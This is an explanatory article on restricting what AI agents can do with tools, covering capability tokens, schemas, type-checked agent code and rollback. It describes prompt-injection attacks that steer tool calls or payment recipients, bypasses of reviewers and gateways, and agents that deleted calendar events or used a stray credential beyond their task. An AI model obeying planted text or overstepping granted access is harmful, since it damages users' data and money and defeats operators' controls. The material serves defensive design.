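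Even a short check can contain a mistake. Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate, which compares the arguments of each tool call with limits set by an operator. An early version let a payment through when the amount was "not a number", because a simple comparison with the ceiling didn't catch that value. As a second safeguard, the shop could give the wrapper a database login without the right to delete.

The protection a handle provides also depends on where the agent's code runs. Python lets code inspect a function in the same process and extract the connection stored inside it. The wrapper therefore restricts a model that can only make tool calls, but not a script that the model writes and the harness runs in the wrapper's process.

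The `revoke` function follows a pattern that Miller and colleagues use to show that a capability can be withdrawn. In their example, Alice gives Bob temporary access to Carol through a forwarder that passes on his messages, and she keeps the switch that turns it off. If Bob has shared the forwarder with Ted, Ted loses access when Bob does. The shop's agent could likewise pass only `read` to a helper agent, and calling `revoke` would cut off both agents.

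*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studjied what happens when an agent keeps access it no longer needs. The paper's system, PORTICO, gives a coding agent a handle for one file when a step requires it and cancels the handle when, for example, the tests pass. A comparison system granted the same handles at the same moments but never cancelled them. The two systems did equally well on the tasks. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to use the agent's old handles, while the comparison system allowed all ten.

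That result mainly confirms that cancellation works as built. A smaller test is more informative about agents. When Santos-Grueiro let the model propose a much broader range of actions under the same enforcement rules, blocked proposals in four episodes rose from 67 to 84. This suggests that leaving unusable actions out of the interface also reduces how often a model attempts them, though four episodes are very few.

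Revocation has a timing problem too. In the Python wrapper, a call that passes `check` just before the shop calls `revoke` may still reach the database. Santos-Grueiro points out that a system handling several requests at once must either put them in a strict order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise, revocation stops only later requests.

### Tokens and effects in L3M

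Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon apply these ideas to a whole harness, L3M. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about its programs. They assume the worst case, in which an attacker has planted text that determines every tool call. Even then, the agent should be able to do only what a human has granted.

A permission passes through L3M in five steps:

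1. A human writes a grant, which lists what the agent may use, such as particular folders, Git servers or websites.
2. When the agent starts, L3M creates one token for each authority in the grant. Each token carries its own limits. The network token, for example, contains the list of hosts that the agent may contact.
3. Every function that touches the outside world belongs to an effect class, such as writing files or using the network, and requires the matching token as an argument. A tool's type lists the effect classes it uses. A web-fetching tool that lists only the network class cannot write a file, because code that tried would not compile.
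4. L3M offers the model only the tools whose effect classes its tokens cover. The other tools are absent.
5. When the model calls a tool, the code that contacts the operating system checks the token's limits once more.

Tokens would offer no protection if any code could create them, so L3M allows only the module that defines a type of token to construct it. An automatic check during every build rejects code that breaks this rule. It also rejects code that writes files or starts programs directly, except in a short list of modules.

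An agent can start child agents, but each child's grant must lie within its parent's. If a parent asks for more, L3M refuses the request instead of trimming it. An agent can also write new tools for itself. L3M checks the code before loading it and gives the new tool only the tokens the agent already has.

By default, L3M sends a call for review if the harness cannot undo it and no token limits its reach. A second model, which has no tools of its own, reads the call and the agent's reason for it, then judges whether the call is safe. The agent can then withdraw the call, choose another method or defend its choice. If the two models still disagree, a human decides. In an unattended session, L3M rejects the call unless the human has set it to approve. Eisenach and colleagues rely on the tokens, not on review, as the security boundary, because both the reviewer and the human can be wrong.

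Lean has checked proofs of several of these properties, but each proof covers one check in the code and leaves something to trust:

| Property | What the proof covers | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens match the grant | Starting an agent creates tokens only for authorities in its grant | The build check, not a proof, prevents code from forging tokens |
| File tools stay in the agent's folders | The text of a path cannot lead out of them | A check at run time has to catch links that lead elsewhere |
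| Children get no more than their parents | Each child's grant lies within its parent's when it starts | A human may later grant a child more |
| New tools add no authority | An accepted tool directly names only permitted functions | Lean's compiler and the code behind the permitted functions must be correct |
| Review applies where it should | The default setting reviews every tool whose effects are neither undoable nor limited by a token | The reviewer's judgement |

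Eisenach and colleagues argue that these parts are safe together but don't prove it, and no proof covers a whole session. The second row shows why the gaps matter, since a proof about the text of a path would not have prevented September's loss of project files, which happened through junctions inside the right folder. L3M's run-time check protects against such a case by refusing to follow symbolic links, the Linux counterpart of junctions.

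### Why a bounded action can still be irreversible

Under L3M's rule, an action need not be reversible if its reach is limited, so a push to a named server needs no review. But the human who named the server approved only the destination, not what the agent sends there. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to read a secret key can copy it into a file and push the file, after which L3M cannot get the key back. L3M can rewind the agent to an earlier turn and restore the files on its own machine, but this does not remove the pushed copy.

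How much protection a bound offers depends on what it limits. Suppose the shop adds refunds to L3M and gives the agent a token that names only the payment provider. Because the token limits the agent to one service, refunds could run without review, but a hijacked agent could pay out whatever the provider allows. Now suppose the token permits one refund for each of the 1,200 dormant accounts, paid only to the account's owner and capped at the balance. The worst outcome is that the shop pays 1,200 customers money it already owes them. Refunds are irreversible in both cases, but only the second token makes review unnecessary.

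A designer should therefore work out the largest loss a token's limits allow before exempting a tool from review. L3M's rule does not include this step. A shop that cannot accept the worst case can set L3M to review every call or narrow the token.

### Signed tokens and references held in a runtime

L3M's tokens are values inside a program. When the agent, the policy and the tools are separate programs, they need a way to pass permission between them, and *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses digitally signed tokens. The model proposes a call and states a purpose chosen from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model then checks, among other things, whether the action is in its catalogue, whether the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and where the sensitive arguments came from. If every check succeeds, the engine signs a token for that action. A gateway forwards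 the call to the tool only after verifying the token.

In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call, and the agent must first obtain permission to read the balance. The token's signature prevents anyone from altering these terms, but it cannot show whether somebody has revoked the token or how many calls remain, so the gateway must track both.

An agent can pass a weaker token to another agent in the same session. If the original token has a budget of *b* calls, expires at time *e* and permits *d* further handovers, the new one must satisfy *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. The action and the resource must stay the same, so a supervisor with a token for the whole customer table cannot use this mechanism to give its helper a token for only one customer.

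Other token formats do allow that. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes macaroons and Biscuit, in which any holder can add restrictions but nobody can remove them. The paper also reports a simulation of a hijacked helper agent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the main agent passed on its own broad credential, the helper could perform all 8,100. With a narrowed token, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, 1.5 on average. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. Their simulation assumed that every call goes through their broker and that an attacker cannot impersonate the agent to which a token belongs. In a test without the second assumption, a stolen token worked.

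In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), the runtime, the software in which the agents run, records each agent's capabilities in its own storage instead of handing out tokens. The 1966 supervisor kept its records in much the same way. Each record names a resource and the permitted operations, and may include an expiry time and a limited number of uses. An operation goes ahead only if the agent has a suitable capability, the operation falls within the limits of the current task, enough budget remains, and any required human approval has arrived. An administrator's approval of a deletion therefore cannot make up for a missing capability.

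Signed tokens suit tools that run on different machines, because a gateway can verify a signature without contacting the policy engine. Keeping records in a runtime leaves no token for an attacker to copy and lets the runtime enforce a revocation at the next check, but everything has to pass through that runtime. Zhang's trusted base includes the Python interpreter, the database that stores the records, and any administrator with access to it. Agent libOS also does not reverse effects on outside services.

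Neither design fully achieves what Hardy wanted. In both, the model names an action and a resource, and other software then looks for a matching permission. The token for sending money covers bank transfers in general, without specifying the recipient. An attacker's text could therefore supply the recipient for a transfer made with the bank customer's authority, a misuse of authority like the one involving Tymshare's compiler. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prevent this with a separate check, which rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content.

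They tested the whole system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks. Over 949 attacked runs, the share of successful attacks fell from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Some of the attacks that still succeeded, there and on a second benchmark, only made the model write particular text, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The others used arguments the policy did not protect, or data it had failed to mark as untrusted.

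Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also wrote a program that checks a policy for contradictions. In a customer-service example, it found that no agent could ever obtain the `delete_customer` capability, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. The shop would welcome that outcome but should not rely on the contradiction, since a programmer might notice and fix it. The shop can get the same result deliberately by leaving `delete_customer` out of the catalogue.

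### CaMeL's capabilities are labels on data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses "capability" differently, to mean a label on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Holding such a label does not entitle an agent to do anything.

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot instruct the first. An interpreter runs the plan and labels the extracted values. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

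Suppose a note in a customer's record contains a bank account number and an instruction to send the refund there. CaMeL labels the number with its source, and the shop's policy can block any refund to an account number taken from a note. The handle for closing accounts lacks this protection because it accepts any dormant account's number, wherever the model found it. But if an employee mistakenly asks the agent to delete a customer, every value comes from a trusted source. The labels then give no grounds for blocking the deletion, whereas an agent with no capability to delete could not carry it out.

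The two approaches therefore work well together. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends adding CaMeL to sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach but not which data it sends through a permitted channel. Eisenach and colleagues show that a designer can also separate the models with grants alone. In their example, a program gives an untrusted web page to a new agent with an empty grant and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" as its answer. The page can still cause a wrong "yes", but it can pass at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent that acts, provided that the timing of the answer reveals nothing.

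### Coarse permissions, stray credentials and legitimate grants

A capability can only be as narrow as the software behind it allows. Stripe, a payment company, lets developers restrict which actions an agent's key permits. Mellafe Zuvic found that, within those restrictions, the public toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. A shop that wants to limit refunds to the customer's balance must write its own wrapper.

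PocketOS could have used the same remedy. Even if Railway offered no token limited to domain changes, a wrapper could have held the broad token and let the agent make only those changes. But anyone else who obtained the token could still have used its full power. PocketOS's agent found the token in a file, and a wrapper would not have helped as long as the agent could still read that file and contact Railway directly.

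AgentCap's guarantee assumes that attackers cannot bypass the gateway, but credentials are plain data, and a database password in a readable file may let them do so. L3M has a related weakness because one of its effect classes obtains credentials for Amazon's cloud services and returns them to the tool that requested them. Amazon's servers, not L3M, then determine what those credentials permit, so Eisenach and colleagues warn that users must still choose carefully which ones to supply. An agent's operator therefore has to remove stray credentials or block the network routes on which they would work.

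Finally, capabilities do not prevent an agent from misusing authority it legitimately holds. Suppose one of the 1,200 dormant customers has written to ask the shop to keep her account open. The agent can still close it, because the handle accepts her account number and the call is within the handle's budget and time limit.

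## Can a tool's definition leave no way to write a destructive call?

The shop agent's handle cannot delete anything, partly because its `read` and `close` functions accept only an account number. A tool schema can set the same kind of limit on any tool call, so that there is no valid way to write a destructive call. How much this prevents depends on which arguments the schema leaves unrestricted and which software enforces it.

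### Two schemas for one job

Suppose the shop has two ways to retire a dormant account. Suspending it blocks logins until the owner asks to come back, and archiving it also takes it off the staff's daily lists. Both keep the record. A programmer could give the agent a tool that runs any database query:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_sql",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
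    "required": ["query"]
  }
}
```

Or the programmer could write a tool for this job alone:

```json
{
  "name": "retire_account",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{5}$" },
      "mode": { "enum": ["suspend", "archive"] }
    },
    "required": ["account_id", "mode"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

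The pattern requires a C, a hyphen and five digits. The `enum` lists the only two modes, and the last line rules out extra fields.

| Request | With `execute_sql` | With `retire_account` |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one customer | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 'C-20417'` | Impossible, because "delete" is not a mode |
| Delete the whole table | `DROP TABLE customers` | Impossible, because no field accepts a command |
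| Erase a customer's email address | `UPDATE customers SET email = NULL WHERE id = 'C-20417'` | Impossible, because no field names a column |
| Archive every customer | `UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived'` | Possible, with one call per customer |
| Archive the wrong customer | The same command with the wrong number | Possible |

`execute_sql` accepts a practically unlimited number of different queries. `retire_account` accepts 200,000 different calls, because the pattern allows 100,000 account numbers and each can be used with two modes. None of these calls deletes a record, provided that the code behind the tool actually suspends or archives the account.

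A small mistake in the schema can undo this protection. A JSON Schema pattern matches anywhere in the text unless the designer anchors it with `^` and `$`. Without these anchors, the pattern would accept `C-20417' OR '1' = '1`. If the server inserted that text directly into a query, the query would apply to every customer.

A programmer can also reopen the hole on purpose. With 1,200 accounts to retire, one call per account may seem slow, so the programmer replaces the account number with a free-text argument, `"filter": { "type": "string" }`, and the server builds its command from it:

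```python
db.execute("UPDATE customers SET status = 'archived' WHERE " + filter)
```

The programmer expects filters such as `last_login < '2025-01-01'`. But `1 = 1` is true of every row, so a single call with that filter archives every customer. If the database driver accepts several commands in one string, `1 = 1; DELETE FROM customers` deletes them all. The filter lets the model write SQL again, even though the mode is still limited to two values.

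The shop can keep the bulk call by replacing the filter with separate fields, such as a cut-off date for the last login and a maximum number of accounts. The server inserts these fields as values into a query that a programmer has written. A wrong date could select the wrong accounts, but it could not add a command. Some free text is still unavoidable. An email tool needs a field for the message, and no schema can exclude every harmful message.

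### Where software enforces a schema

Software can enforce a schema while the model writes a call or when the call reaches the server.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. Constrained decoding removes the candidates that could not lead to a valid call. After the model has written `"mode": "`, the only candidates left are those that begin "suspend" or "archive", so it cannot write "delete". This prevents malformed calls, but it can turn a request that should have failed into one that succeeds. If a planted email leads the model to attempt a deletion with `retire_account`, the decoder forces the model to choose one of the two valid modes, and the server may archive an account that nobody wanted to retire.

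Constrained decoding restricts only the text that the decoder produces. A script written by the agent, or another program with the same credential, can send the server anything. Validation at the server checks every call that arrives, whatever its source, so only validation is a security boundary.

The validator has to enforce every restriction the designer relies on. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets an input schema use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). By default, that version treats `format` as a description only, so a field with the format "date" may accept any text unless the server's programmers turn the check on.

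Checking a value's form also cannot establish who may use it. The July revision removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A schema can require the handle to have a certain length, but the server must separately check that the caller may use it. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, advises servers to check the handle's ownership against the caller's identity on every call.

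### Hints that enforce nothing

In the Model Context Protocol, tools can carry advisory annotations such as `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint`. According to *Class ToolAnnotations*, in the documentation for one of the protocol's official programming libraries, clients (the programs that connect a model to servers) should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from servers they do not trust.

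The hints are meant for the client's user interface. In a March blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a client that runs a tool without confirmation when a trusted server has marked it read-only, but requests confirmation when the server has marked it destructive. The server runs `delete_customer` the same way whatever the hint. A false hint can do harm, because the client might run a deletion tool marked read-only without the confirmation it would otherwise have requested.

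The post also quotes a proposal for richer labels, which would record whether a tool reads private data, handles untrusted content or can send data out. The software running the agent would then block any chain of actions that combined all three. This would be a real restriction, though it would still depend on correct labels. Microsoft points out that the protocol itself covers how clients discover and call tools but defines no layer that decides whether a particular call may run.

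### Removing tools from the list

A designer can also remove a tool from the list the agent receives, instead of narrowing the tool's arguments. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this approach with written instructions. The test used a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into using a tool outside its role. In one task, an analytics agent receives a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer and demanding an urgent $5,000 refund.

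Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions: with between 71 and 182 tools and no guidance, with the same tools and a prompt that listed the permitted ones and forbade the rest, and with only the permitted tools. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose an unauthorised tool.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Other tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
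| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The description of the experiment shows that the models in the "no guidance" column had no instructions about whether to use the tools, but their figures are often mislabeled. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites them as the result of prompt-only control, and Uppala's own abstract attributes them to models explicitly told not to use the tools. Adding instructions cut Llama's rate by 62 percentage points and Qwen's by only 11.5.

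The zeros are a result of the design, not a finding about the models, because a model cannot choose a tool from a list that doesn't include it. Uppala's system also checks the agent's role again when a call arrives, so that leaving a tool off the list is not the only safeguard.

The rates in the other two columns probably overstate what an agent would do in practice, because the test forced the models to call a tool every time. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline, which included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. When the prompt listed the permitted tools, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests, while Llama made no call for only 13%. Llama's figure was 29% when the system removed the other tools, so it still usually responded to an impossible request by calling a permitted tool. All three models are also small or old by the standards of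 late 2026, and current models may follow such lists more reliably.

Filtering can also change how well an agent does its permitted work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the filter, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The system blocked none of the permitted calls the models attempted. Uppala attributes the differences to the filter changing which tools the models could see.

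Uppala's filter sorts tools by subject, such as payments or analytics, so an agent with a payments role gets every payments tool, including the one that issues refunds. Designers can instead divide tools by effect. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a GitHub system in which the agent's tool server can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions makes the changes.

### Checking a whole program

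Many agents now write short programs that combine several operations, because this takes fewer steps than making separate tool calls. Even if each operation has a schema, such a program can still leak data by combining two permitted operations.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built at the Swiss university EPFL. The agent writes a program in Scala, a general-purpose programming language, and submits it as the text argument of a single tool. Like the query in `execute_sql`, that argument can be any text, but a compiler checks the program before any of it runs.

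The compiler works with types, which describe the kinds of values each part of a program accepts or produces. An experimental Scala 3 feature called capture checking lets a value's type also list the capabilities the value can use. A capability here is a reference that carries authority, as in the object-capability model. For example, `String ->{f} Unit` describes a function that takes text, returns nothing useful, and may use the file `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit`, with no braces, cannot use any capability, so it cannot write to a file, contact the network or print.

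TACIT wraps secret data in a container called `Classified`. The agent's program can transform the contents only through a method called `map`, which accepts only functions that use no capabilities. The compiler accepts this program, which computes the length of a key:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data/secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(text => text.trim.length)
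}
```

The result stays in a `Classified` container. The compiler rejects the next program, because printing requires a capability that a function inside `map` may not use:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data/secrets") {
  val key = readClassified("/data/secrets/key.txt")
  key.map(text => println(text))
}
```

The compiler returns an error, and the agent can correct the program and resubmit it. The agent can still work with the secret by sending it to a separate trusted model, whose answer comes back in another `Classified` container. If the program prints a container, the agent sees only asterisks, while the user sees the contents on a different channel.

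The file capability in these examples exists only inside the braces. A program that saves it for later use does not compile. The compiler cannot check every limit, so TACIT's library stops a program at run time if it tries to access a path outside the folder it requested.

The guarantee would fail if a program could disguise a value's type. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program inspect and alter itself. The guarantee still depends on the compiler, the software that runs the program, and a library of about 1,000 lines all being correct. Computer-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode needs its own proof.

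The test of the system used a software project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and keys for online services. Each model ran the same 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with them as plain text. Of these trials, 120 combined an ordinary task with planted text meant to make the agent reveal a secret. In the other 11, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as somebody entitled to them.

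| Model | Leaks with `Classified` | Leaks with plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 131 | 2 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 of 131 | 11 of 131 |

With plain text, Sonnet resisted all the planted instructions but gave in to two users who pretended to have authority. MiniMax revealed secrets in eight of the 11 trials with a malicious user. The zeros with TACIT are stronger evidence than the small number of trials suggests, because the compiler applies the same rule to every program, whichever model writes it. Agents completed about as many benchmark tasks with TACIT as with ordinary tool calls.

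Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks used to test AgentCap. Over 963 attacked runs with each of two other models, the benchmark recorded one successful attack. In that run, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which the attacker had planted another hotel's name, and the benchmark counted the mention of that name as a successful attack.

### Deletions that pass the type check

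The 131 trials measured whether secrets leaked and did not test whether an agent could destroy anything. TACIT's library gives every file a `delete` method, so this program also compiles:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/data") {
  access("/data/customers.db").delete()
}
```

The program uses only the file capability it requested, and the compiler treats a deletion like any other use of that capability. The libraries for the benchmark tasks also allow destructive calls. The airline library includes `cancelReservation`, which takes a reservation number as text. A call with any text compiles, and if the text matches a reservation's number, the call cancels that reservation. The office library includes `deleteEmail` and `deleteFile`.

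A designer can use the same type system to exclude deletion, but only by deciding to treat it as a separate power. The simplest way is to leave the method out of the library. If other programs need the method, the shop's programmers could require a special permission for it:

```scala
def archive(id: AccountId): Unit
def delete(id: AccountId)(using DeletePermission): Unit
```

The word `using` makes the permission work like one of L3M's tokens. A program that calls `delete` compiles only if it already holds a `DeletePermission`, which the shop never gives to the agent. TACIT uses the same technique to protect the method that unwraps `Classified` data. But if a programmer forgets the `using` clause on another destructive method, the compiler won't report an error.

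Permission systems outside programming languages also depend on the designer's categories. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that gives agents separate permissions to read, write or create particular resources, such as the calendar entries for one day. By convention, "write" covers both changing and deleting an entry. The paper mentions an agent that is asked to find room for a meeting and deletes other events to do so. A user who gave the agent write permission so that it could move a meeting would also have permitted that deletion. The calendar's developers could define a separate "delete" action, which the system supports but does not require.

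Data can fall outside a designer's categories too. Lee and Lee tested a rule that removes protected fields from a tool's results before the model receives them. The protected values reached the model in all 105 cases when the rule was only an instruction in the prompt, and in none when software applied it to the tool call. But in seven further cases the protected values appeared outside the fields the rule named, and the model received them every time.

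External commands are another gap. TACIT lets a program request permission to run named commands, such as `git` or `python`, but the Scala compiler cannot check what those commands do. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is then no stronger than the list of permitted commands. TACIT's strict mode blocks file commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, but a Python script can delete files without `rm`, and `git clean` deletes files that Git does not track. Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical.

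### The right tool with the wrong value

Even if the designer has classified every operation correctly, a valid call can contain a harmful value. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a planted message tells the agent to use a different account. The correct and fraudulent payments both call `send_money` with a text string and a number, so a schema that checks only the form of these values accepts both. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

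Their system, ToolFence, controls where each value comes from:

1. A separate model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, but no outside material. It writes a record of what the task permits.
2. For each argument, the record requires an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record, requires a value from a named field in a particular tool's output, or allows any value. It also sets the stage of the task at which the call may happen and how many times.
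3. Before each call, ordinary code compares the arguments with the record. In the example, the recipient must match the one in the bill, and the agent may pay only once.
4. If the task needs a step that the record omits, another model reviews the request for it and may add a permission.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with and without its value checks, on a benchmark of attacks through tool results and stored memory, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent. Without any defence, 45.4% of attacks succeeded. The rate fell to 24.0% when ToolFence checked the tool but not the values, and to 5.1% with the full system.

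Another test used 285 unauthorised calls. A permission that named only the tool let through about 89% of them. Also specifying the source of each value reduced this to about 81%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to about 41%, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to under 2%. The stage and use limits blocked 226 calls and the source check blocked 23, but these figures do not show how common each kind of attack is, because Li and colleagues had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test set.

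The shop can remove some arguments, which is simpler than checking them. A refund tool that accepts an amount and a recipient needs a check on both. If the tool accepts only an account number, the server can look up the balance and send it to the owner's original payment method, so an attacker has no field for entering another bank account. The account number still needs the same check as in the handle for closing accounts.

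ToolFence's trusted base includes the model that writes its records and the model that reviews the omitted steps. In tests, attackers exploited this by spreading their instructions over many steps of a long task, which sometimes led the reviewing model to grant overly broad permissions. Between 20.1% and 38.3% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model.

Five of the 285 calls tested got past every check, all of them in a single banking task. The user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Because the number came from an approved source, ToolFence allowed the payment.

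## How far can rollback undo what an agent has done?

ToolFence approved the payment to the false landlord because the attacker's account number came from the user's request. Limits on tools and arguments cannot catch every such mistake, so a designer also has to plan for wrong actions that go through. Rollback leaves the destructive operation in the interface but can make its effect temporary. It works only if somebody recorded the earlier state and the effect stayed inside a system the shop can restore.

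### The log behind a database transaction

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps in full or drops in full. Suppose the shop's agent closes three accounts in transaction 88. The database writes a log as it goes:

```text
begin   88
change  88  C-20417  status  old: open       new: closed
change  88  C-20418  status  old: open       new: closed
change  88  C-20419  status  old: suspended  new: closed
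commit  88
```

The database saves each log entry to disk before it saves the changed row, so it can always find the old value. If the harness aborts the transaction before the commit, the database reads the entries from the bottom up and puts back "suspended", "open" and "open". It does the same after a power failure if it finds changes for transaction 88 but no commit. Once the commit is on disk, the changes are permanent. Some databases, such as PostgreSQL, keep the old row versions in the table instead of the log, with the same result for the user.

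The old values matter because a programmer who undid the job by setting all three accounts to "open" would reopen the one in the third row, which its owner had suspended.

An abort works only before the commit. Afterwards, an administrator can often combine an older backup with the saved log to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. But if the agent made its mistake at 10:05 and the shop noticed at 14:00, restoring the 10:00 version would discard four hours of customers' orders. It is safer to rebuild the old version on a separate server and copy back only the damaged rows.

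Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, applied transactions to language models. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the model's code beforehand. Their system, GoEX, therefore acts first and then lets the user keep or undo the result. For databases, the user chooses between two policies:

- Versioning leaves the transaction open until the user decides. The database guarantees the undo, but other users may have to wait.
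- Reversal saves the change at once and has the model write a second command that undoes it. Nobody has to wait, but the undo is only as good as the model's command.

GoEX tests a reversal on a miniature database, which the model also generates. If every account in the miniature were open, a command that set each status to "open" would pass the test but restore C-20419 to the wrong status on the live table.

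A transaction also protects the shop only if the harness controls the commit. An agent with an `execute_sql` tool can send `COMMIT` itself. Some commands also commit automatically. Dropping a table in MySQL, for example, ends the open transaction and makes its changes permanent, whereas PostgreSQL can still roll the drop back.

### Disposable copies

The shop can avoid undoing changes to live data by giving the agent a copy to work on, called a branch. The branch can start from a snapshot, which records the contents of a disk or database at one moment. Copying everything would be slow, so many storage systems use copy-on-write. A new branch shares all its blocks of data with the original, and the system copies a block only when somebody changes it. If the 1,200 dormant accounts sit in 1,200 separate blocks of 8 kilobytes each, closing them in a branch takes about 10 megabytes of new space,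 however large the customer table is. If the agent drops the table in its branch, the shop discards the branch and still has the original.

Keeping the agent's work is harder because customers have been changing the live database in the meantime, so the shop can't just replace it with the branch. It has to extract the agent's changes and apply each one only if the live row still has the value the agent started from. This step also gives a reviewer a list of the rows that differ, where a missing customer is easier to notice than in a script.

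Version control offers similar protection for files. GoEX uses Git and confines the agent to a directory that Git tracks, because Git cannot restore anything outside it. Patil and colleagues note that versioning large directories can take a lot of space. The history must also be stored where the agent cannot delete it, unlike the Git folder that the September script damaged.

A branch isolates only the data inside it. If the agent still has the live email tool, it will write to real customers about accounts that are closed only in the copy.

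### Deletions that can wait

When the agent has to work on live data, the shop can still keep deleted records recoverable for a stated period. The periods in this table are examples.

| Arrangement | What happens when the agent deletes a record | Recovery period | What can still destroy the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred deletion | The database hides the record, and a separate job erases it later | 30 days | Anyone who can run the erasing job early or shorten the delay |
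| Retention lock on a stored copy | The live record disappears, but the storage service refuses to erase or overwrite the copy before a fixed date | Until that date | A lock that an administrator can lift, or a date that passes before anyone notices |
| Backup under a separate credential | The live record disappears, but the agent's credential gives no access to the backup | As long as the shop keeps the backup | Anyone who obtains the second credential |

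Deferred deletion changes what the delete call does. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before deleting a volume. This protects only against calls that go through the modified code. If the agent can also send database commands, `DELETE FROM customers` erases the rows immediately unless the shop has revoked the login's permission to delete them. A lock or a separate backup works however the agent reaches the live data, because the surviving copy is elsewhere.

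Copies also have limits. If the shop makes a backup at 02:00 and the agent deletes the table at 15:00, the backup lacks 13 hours of changes. If the shop keeps 14 nightly backups and discovers a wrong change after 20 days, every backup contains the error. A backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work, as Mastiff found. Keeping deleted records can also conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data erased, so the shop cannot keep them for as long as it likes.

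For services the shop doesn't run, the harness may have to make the copy. Patil and colleagues suggest saving an email locally before the agent deletes it from Gmail, where the user has no administrator access to the underlying storage.

### Sagas and the email that stays sent

Closing 1,200 accounts might take two hours, and a transaction that stays open that long can make other users' transactions wait. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, so that other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

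Suppose a saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If Tⱼ fails, the system runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. The reverse order matters when two steps change the same thing. If one step changes an address from A to B and the next changes it from B to C, undoing the later step first restores A. Undoing the earlier step first would write A and then B, leaving the wrong address.

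For one customer with a balance of $40, the shop's saga looks like this:

| Step | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: mark the account closed | C₁: reopen it | Any login that failed in the meantime |
| T₂: refund $40 | C₂: charge $40 | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a fee |
| T₃: email the owner | C₃: send a correction | The first email |

If the refund fails, the shop only has to reopen the account. If the email service rejects the message, the shop charges the customer the $40 again and reopens the account, and the customer may notice only the refund and the new charge. That charge is a new action and can fail, for instance because the card has expired, so the shop needs a person to handle those cases.

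Now suppose that all three steps succeed, and the shop then discovers that this customer had written asking to keep her account open. Nothing failed, so no compensation starts automatically. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site on connecting software systems, points out that an action can succeed and still contain an error that somebody notices only later, such as a wrong price in an offer letter. A shop employee must therefore start the compensations. The employee can offset the refund, reopen the account and email a correction, but the customer has already read the first email saying that her account was closed.

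The shop can avoid some mistaken emails by sending each email only after the closure and the refund have succeeded, or by holding it for a later decision.

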